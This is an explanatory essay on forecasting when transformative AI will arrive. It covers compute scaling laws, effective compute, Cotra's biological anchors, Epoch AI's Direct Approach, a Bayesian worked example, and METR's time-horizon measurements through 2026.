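# Momentum versus proof: what growth in AI compute shows about when transformative AI will arrive

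## What trend evidence and proof of arrival each show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, a definition Holden Karnofsky proposed in a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that later forecasters have often defined it in measurable terms, as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Language models drafted the text of this RAND Corporation survey of the field, and human researchers checked it.

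No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, so predictions of when one will have to rely on indirect evidence, and most people use growth. Companies train each generation of models with far more computation than the last, test scores are rising, and investors are paying for more data centres. Many forecasters conclude from these trends that the milestone is only years away. How well growth supports that conclusion depends on the intermediate steps in the argument, which start with a few technical quantities.

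### Compute, error and usefulness

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most advanced models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

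People expect more compute to buy better models because of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss fell along a power law in compute that held across eight orders of magnitude. The general form is

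L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the compute, a a constant, L∞ a floor that no amount of compute removes, and α the exponent that sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found α to be about 0.05, which is small. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes roughly a million times the compute.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can change from one experimental regime to another. The curve also appears only when researchers tune their models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) got an accurate law for small models after trying 256 training configurations at each size, but they could not estimate one reliably with 16.

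The formula predicts a model's error in guessing the next token, not its usefulness. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether reducing this error would improve performance on the language tasks people care about, and later results are mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling trend in only 39% of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, plateaus on others and gets worse on others still. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which models with similar training compute perform very differently because of post-training, the further tuning that follows the main run.

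Overall capability, however, does seem to follow compute. Models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities if their training data is the same, even when nobody could have named those capabilities beforehand. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, emphasizes that average performance over many tasks is more predictable than performance on single tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a forecasting network that predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%. But it is much harder to predict the level of compute at which a particular capability will appear, and a milestone is usually a claim about particular capabilities.

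Forecasters account for better algorithms by multiplying compute by the gain from algorithms, and they call the product effective compute. For example, a new method that reaches the same loss with half the operations doubles effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law with an added term for calendar time to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated a halving time of about nine months for image recognition.

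A single multiplier for algorithmic progress is convenient but rough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gain from the algorithm therefore depends on how much compute the developer has, and some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may be compute growth counted twice. The study's models were tiny, with under 30 million parameters, so its account of gains at today's scale is an extrapolation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but lists its faults. One fault matters a good deal for dating milestones. Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster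 than they create new ones, and effective compute does not separate the two effects.

### The argument from momentum

With these terms the usual inference can be set out in full.

1. The inputs to AI, above all effective compute, are growing fast.
2. Capability follows the inputs.
3. The growth will last.
4. The milestone lies at a known point on the trend line.

Therefore the date is near.

Epoch AI's article is among the fullest defences of this way of thinking. It argues that compute is the main driver of progress, that data shortages will probably not stop the growth soon, and that algorithmic progress may also depend on compute, since researchers need hardware to test ideas. It gives a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043. It also acknowledges that the weak point is the need to map training compute to performance, because there is little data on how AI is improving at most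 tasks in the economy.

Trend data can support the first three premises. The fourth is different in kind, and a line of algebra shows why. Let effective compute stand at C₀ today and multiply by g every year, and let the milestone arrive when it reaches a threshold C*. The wait in years is then

t = log(C*/C₀) / log(g)

Measurement gives C₀ and g, but only a lower bound on C*, since the threshold is higher than any level of compute reached so far. More data points would make the estimate of g more precise but would not determine C*. An estimate of the threshold has to come from other evidence, such as the estimates of the computation in a human brain used in the 2020 biological anchors report. Sarma and colleagues write that the link from brain-equivalent compute to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

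Defenders of momentum can fairly reply that the threshold hardly matters under fast exponential growth. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms halve the requirement every eight months, effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year. A tenfold mistake in C* then shifts the date by only about ten months, and a mistake of ten orders of magnitude shifts it by less than nine years. This reply holds only while the fast growth lasts. If effective compute merely doubled each year, a mistake of ten orders of magnitude would shift the date by 33 years. A forecaster who is vague about the threshold therefore relies more heavily on the premise that growth will last.

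The extrapolation also assumes that some amount of compute is enough to reach the milestone, and the choice of milestone can change the predicted date by more than any plausible error in g. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents had the same trend evidence for both questions, so the 69-year gap came from the wording.

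### A trend, a precursor, an arrival

News about AI progress tends to blur three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a trend has continued, with another year's compute, spending or test scores coming in about where past growth predicted. A stronger claim is that someone has demonstrated a precursor, meaning a capability that should appear shortly before the milestone and would be surprising if the milestone were far off. For example, an AI system that took a research question to a finished, correct result without human help might be a precursor of automated research. The strongest claim is that the milestone has arrived, which requires a system to meet a criterion that someone wrote down beforehand. Without a criterion set in advance, people can too easily pick something a new model happens to do well and decide that it was always the test.

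Even a flawless laboratory demonstration would not show that transformative AI had arrived, because the term is defined by effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes economies or security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas software can spread quickly over networks that already exist. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

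### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each kind of evidence should move a forecaster. The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. All the numbers below are invented. Each row of the table starts from the same prior, a 20% probability that transformative AI arrives within three years and an 80% probability that it arrives later or never.

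| Evidence over the next year | Probability if within three years | Probability if later | New probability of "within three years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows, as nearly everyone expected | 0.95 | 0.85 | about 22% |
| Compute grows, though half of the "later" view had expected a stall | 0.95 | 0.5 | about 32% |
| Developers demonstrate a precursor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Developers try for the precursor and fail | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10% |

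In the top row, the calculation is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 against 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, and 0.19 is about 22% of the total. A year of strong growth therefore raises the forecaster's probability only from 20% to about 22%, because people who think the milestone is decades away mostly expected that growth too.

The second row keeps the same growth but changes what the "later" view predicted. Suppose half of that view had rested on an imminent stall and gave continued growth only a 15% chance, while the other half gave it 85%, for an average of 0.5. The forecaster now moves to 32% on short timelines. The people who predicted a stall drop from 40% to about 10%, and those who expected compute to keep growing and the milestone to be far off anyway rise from 40% to about 58%, gaining more percentage points than the short-timelines camp. Momentum is strong evidence only against views that predicted its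 end, so the forecaster still has to address the view that growth will continue and the milestone will come late.

The precursor moves the estimate to 60% because it would have only a 0.1 probability of appearing in a world where the milestone is distant. When people argue about whether a demonstration "counts", they are in effect arguing about this probability. If the precursor were a result on a benchmark whose questions had leaked into the training data, it might be four times as likely to appear in the "later" world, and the same announcement would then raise the estimate only to 27%.

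The opposite error is to treat missing proof as ruling out transformative AI soon. In the bottom row, a failed attempt halves the probability of arrival within three years, but that still leaves 10%. If nobody tried, or nobody could have observed the result, the missing proof should change the forecast very little.

### Why people extrapolate anyway

Extrapolation has a respectable record. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, lasted for decades, even as many of the manufacturing techniques behind it were replaced. Scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude of compute. Predictions that a trend is about to flatten have often done worse. Examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, include energy forecasters who predicted every year that solar installation would level off, and United Nations demographers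 who repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling. Both trends continued. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* also describe a recent case from AI, in which results from new models contradicted a predicted plateau in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete.

The essay accepts that every exponential ends, and uses Lindy's law as the default when nobody knows when. Under this law, a process that has lasted T years will, at the median, last another T. In the essay's version, the chance of surviving at least s more years is T/(T + s), so an AI trend seven years old has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of breaking within two years. That is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the mechanism, and anyone who announces a plateau needs to give a reason. The law bears on whether growth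 will last, but not on the threshold for transformative AI.

Critics reply that people know something about what drives the trend and should use that knowledge. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, notes that a few good years at Tesla, extrapolated far enough, would have the company taking over the world economy. Nobody believes this, because everyone understands what would prevent it. On whether AI revenue will keep climbing, the post concludes, "The answer to that question is not in the chart." *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) similarly warns that a graph of capability over time also reflects rapid growth in compute, staff, data and capital. If that growth slows, yearly capability gains will slow too, even if the scaling laws hold perfectly.

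As is well known, extrapolation cannot foresee breaks in a trend, which can occur in either direction. The airspeed record, another of the essay's examples, rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, when the last technology reached its limit and no one had sufficient reason to pay for the next. A breakthrough would raise the growth rate or lower the threshold, making the extrapolated date too late. Even a ceiling derived from the trend itself can move. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their scaling laws conflicted at around 10^24 FLOP, where loss would have had to fall below what the available data allowed, and they suggested that language models might reach their maximum performance near there. The conflict depended on their finding that efficient training needs little extra data as compute grows. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues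 found that data should grow as fast as model size, which removed the basis for that ceiling.

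## Biological anchors: dating transformative AI from compute

The best-known attempt to estimate the threshold C* is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report from Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer might be able to get enough computation to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI if run in many copies. She split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford that much.

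### How much computation it might take

The human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require. It is hard to decide which biological process to count. A person matures over about thirty years, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the brain's design, and estimates based on these two periods differ by a factor of 10^17. Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors.

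| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, learning from feedback over seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback over 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
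| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, feedback over 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and takes 10^9 seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, it performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. For evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment over 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

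The three neural network anchors are less direct. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at about ten times the speed of a brain and have as many parameters as present-day networks of that speed would have. She then estimated the cost of training it as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

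For the long-horizon anchor, F is 10^16 and P is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. Cotra's scaling estimate of 1,700 × P^0.8 gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Multiplying F by the number of data points and a horizon of one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. This is close to the 10^38 in the table, but not an exact match, because the model's medians come from whole distributions. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the result would be a million times smaller.

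Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be long because a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, an ability that evolution selected for over generations lasting months or years. But it could be short because human feedback can stand in for distant results, and a model can build long arguments out of short reasoning steps. In one of her illustrations, a developer spends a fixed share of the training data on the shortest skills, the same share of what remains on the next shortest, and so on. Raising the guess for that share from 20% to 80% shortens the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes and cuts the compute requirement about 150,000-fold.

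Cotra also adjusted for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI by 2020. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, took about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million to train, and companies would have paid far more for a transformative model. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and assigned less probability to those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and about 10% under the short-horizon anchor, both of which had predicted early success, and less than 5% under the others.

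The last step is a weighted average. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three neural network anchors, including 30% to the medium-horizon one. She gave 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors and 5% to the lifetime anchor. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low.

### When someone could afford it

On the supply side, Cotra assumed three trends. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

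A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. The price halves twice by 2025, so $1 billion then buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The anchor's median requirement is 75 million times larger. By the late 2040s, spending has reached its ceiling of roughly $450 billion, which provides a factor of 450. Cheaper chips and better algorithms must provide the remaining factor of about 170,000. If the price keeps halving at the same rate and algorithms halve the requirement every three years, that takes 24 years, and supply meets the requirement around 2049.

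The full model, with all the anchors, gives an 8% probability by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra's personal view at the time was similar. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

These are probabilities that enough computation is affordable, which is a weaker claim than that the system exists. For example, Cotra estimated that in 2020 it would have cost about $200 million to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Large companies could have paid that, but none had built such a model, which did not surprise her because it would not have been worth much. An affordable system may also not get built because nobody knows how to set up the training. On the long-horizon anchor, developers would need tasks that last subjective years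 and a way to grade them.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could delay it. She expected the model to understate the chance for later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then.

### Early objections

The combined distribution gives some real probability to requirements from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Under Cotra's trends, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year, so crossing 20 orders of magnitude takes more than fifty years, even if no trend slows. Someone who already thought transformative AI was 10 to 100 years away would learn rather little about the date from it. The final curve is also too narrow, because the model includes no uncertainty about the growth rates.

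The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, concerned the draft's "ecumenical" approach to the anchors. Averaging over them preserves all of their disagreement. Treating them as independent, noisy measurements of one quantity would give a much tighter curve, but the added precision seems hard to justify because the anchors are rival theories of what matters.

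Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the method entirely, arguing that machines need not use computation the way brains do. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised, but he argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date of transformative AI.

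That is a more modest and better claim, but its upper limit depends on where Cotra capped improvements in the price of compute and in algorithms. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that the evolution anchor reaches a 50% probability only around 2090 and then stays there, whereas every other anchor reaches 50% by 2060. The curve flattens because affordable compute grows only as fast as the economy once those caps are reached.

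Critics also doubted the growth rates. Spending that doubles every two years cannot for long outpace an economy that takes more than twenty years to double, which is why Cotra included the 1% ceiling. Her price forecast was more open to doubt. She knew that prices had recently been falling more slowly than she projected, but she counted on specialised chips and new technologies such as optical computing to restore the faster pace.

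### Other forecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast catastrophic risks and related trends. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on past questions. Some questions closely resembled the inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* runs the superforecasters' answers through that model.

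| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 years from 2025 to 2040, then more slowly | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' numbers, the probability of affordable compute by 2050 drops from about 46% to 20%, and the median date moves to around 2090. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of this change than any other input. The comparison is inexact in places. For example, the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but their question covered only image recognition, and only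 up to 2030.

The superforecasters' own timelines were much longer than even these results imply. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, against about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs. One reason is that the model's figure covers only whether enough compute is affordable, while the survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds every earlier year's by more than 15%. If the superforecasters had accepted the 35%, their 3.75% would imply that affordable compute had about a one-in-nine chance of producing such growth by 2070.

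The forecasters probably did not accept the model. Based on the tournament discussions, Hadshar thinks they would have rejected some of its assumptions, especially its estimate of the training requirement, which no XPT question covered. Their answers are also too inconsistent to rely on heavily. They put the chance of growth above 15% by 2100 at 3%, lower than their figure for the same event by 2070.

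### Replacing the brain with a scaling law

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the requirement without using biology. It starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the year before:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor on the loss. The excess, L − E, measures how far a model's text differs statistically from human text. As the excess shrinks, a judge has to read more text to tell the two apart. Epoch AI asks how much computation would reduce the excess enough for a model to write scientific work that a judge cannot tell from an expert's. It considers this a strong candidate for a transformative task.

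Suppose a judge wants odds of 20 to 1 before calling a text artificial. An ideal judge needs about 3/(L − E) tokens, where L − E is the model's excess loss and 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Human judges need more tokens, by a factor of 53 according to the median estimate in a poll of Epoch AI's staff. To write a typical scientific paper of 5,600 tokens without being detected, a model therefore needs an excess loss of about 0.03. Reaching that loss takes roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP under Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law.

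This calculation no longer relies on the brain, but its result is still uncertain. There were no reliable data on how quickly trained people spot machine-written text, and the middle 70% of the polled distribution for the slowdown runs from about 10 to 290. Because the scaling law's exponents are small, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the required computation by more than nine orders of magnitude, about as much as the whole range of horizon lengths does in Cotra's model.

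Epoch AI then lowered the requirement, arguing that imitating human text is unlikely to be the most compute-efficient way to automate reasoning. Combining the adjusted requirement with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms gave a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, more than twenty years before Cotra's. In the accompanying text, Epoch AI calls the parameter estimates "highly speculative" and cautions that the output is not the authors' overall view.

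A low prediction error may not be enough for transformative work, because a judge who sees only a paper's text cannot tell whether the experiment took place. A fluent paper with invented data might pass while adding nothing to science. Low error would still be some evidence that a model could do such work. To write papers that experts could not distinguish from human work over thousands of words, a model would have to keep long arguments consistent and get technical details right, since mistakes would give it away.

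Average loss is also an insensitive measure of whether a piece of reasoning works, because a proof can fail at a single step whose few tokens barely affect the average. The weak link that Lourie and colleagues documented between loss and performance on particular tasks is another reason for caution. The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, and Epoch AI applies it to scientific writing at levels of loss far below those anyone had measured. The Direct Approach counts transformative AI as having arrived once effective compute passes the requirement, so it assumes that enough compute will produce transformative AI, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

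### How the forecast has aged

Tom Davidson published a revised version of Cotra's model in 2023. He added recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors, so that growth speeds up as the threshold approaches. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's estimates of what had happened since 2020 and with companies' plans for the next few years. Scott Alexander drew on that comparison for his 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and applied most of it to Cotra's model as well.

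Alexander finds that Cotra was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that effective compute was a workable measure of progress, the claims her contemporaries doubted most. She and Davidson also came close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of chips. Other parameters and some of the tournament's forecasts were further off.

| Parameter | Forecast | Later estimate |
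|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from algorithms | about 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 3-fold |
| Growth in the length of training runs | left out (Cotra, Davidson) | part of a 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | about 2.4-fold after 2025 (Cotra's trends multiplied together) | 10.7-fold |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 (Cotra, 2020) | 3.8 × 10^18 (Cotra's own revision, 2022) |
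| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 (XPT) | $61 million in 2023 |

Cotra's forecast was furthest off on algorithmic progress. Her main source, a study of image recognition, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, had halved about every 16 months. She suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower, since nobody could optimise for it directly, so she lengthened the halving time to 2–3.5 years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

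The later estimate is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures for language models that put the halving time at six to eight months, which fits the threefold yearly gain in the table. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk, gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the computation needed to match a capability some model has already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That figure includes post-training, and it measures how quickly catching up comes to need less computation, which may be a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves.

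Faster growth brings the date much closer. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025, and can keep growing at that rate for eight years, the rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives about 2033 instead of 2049. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

But transformative AI has not yet arrived, so Alexander's verdict that the original date was about twenty years too late rests on comparing Cotra's median with what forecasters expect now, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Many of those forecasters have watched the same growth in compute, which may have influenced their dates. Alexander also says the anchors match how far AI still seems to have to go, but he calls this a subjective impression.

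Better growth estimates cannot show which anchor is right, but faster growth makes the choice matter less. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 34 years apart at the 2.4-fold yearly growth Cotra assumed, but less than 13 years apart if growth continues at 10.7-fold a year.

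## METR's time horizon: extending a capability trend

Cotra and Epoch AI both had to convert computation into capability, and that conversion was the weakest part of their forecasts. Another approach is to measure capability directly and extend the trend. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, publishes the best-known such trend. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off.

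Hours of human work are easier to reason about than FLOP, because people can argue sensibly about whether a system that handles month-long projects would transform the economy, but almost nobody has intuitions about 10^34 operations. Someone still has to choose what task length would count as transformative, though, and METR's measurements are reliable only up to about two working days.

### How METR measures a horizon

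Ordinary benchmarks are poor for tracking long-run progress because models soon answer nearly every question on a test, and their scores can't be compared with scores on the harder test that researchers write next. Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that METR got around this by timing people on tasks from three different tests, which put all the tasks on one scale.

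The shortest tasks are single steps in a programmer's work and take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Longer ones come from HCAST, a collection that covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and from RE-Bench, a set of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describes one of the longest, which is to write a program that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

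*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, describes how METR measures time horizons. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and uses the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. It gives each model six attempts at every task and scores them automatically.

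Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, using the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours if β is 1, and a little over two hours if β is 0.7.

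The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

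### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR decided against an S-curve because growth had not slowed, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

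In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that update and predate METR's March correction of a curve-fitting error. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos figure comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

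| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | roughly 16 hours | at the limit of METR's reliable range |

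Horizons have clearly grown a great deal, but the pace depends on which years and which tasks go into the estimate.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The top row barely changes because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, replacing part of the test made progress look about a fifth faster. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the GPT-5 estimate by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but the 89-day figure rests on few models and a short period.

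*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It bases this prediction on the limits of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. This training used little computation at first, so companies could expand it much faster than their total computation. That extra growth has to end once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of that total.

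The prediction is reasonable, but forecasts of slower progress have a poor recent record. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog whose author works at METR, published forecasts for software engineering on 14 January 2026. By February, the author thought they were much too conservative.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

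This makes some of the growth after GPT-4 less impressive, since models were then crossing the easy stretch, but it does not explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months. Two estimates with wide intervals are not enough to establish a growth rate, but they show no sign of a slowdown beyond the easy stretch.

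### Why METR ran out of tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the suite has plenty of tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the fitted curve could cross 50% almost anywhere beyond them. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends so far upward. Its upper end is 13 times its lower end, or almost four doublings. David Rein, a METR researcher quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

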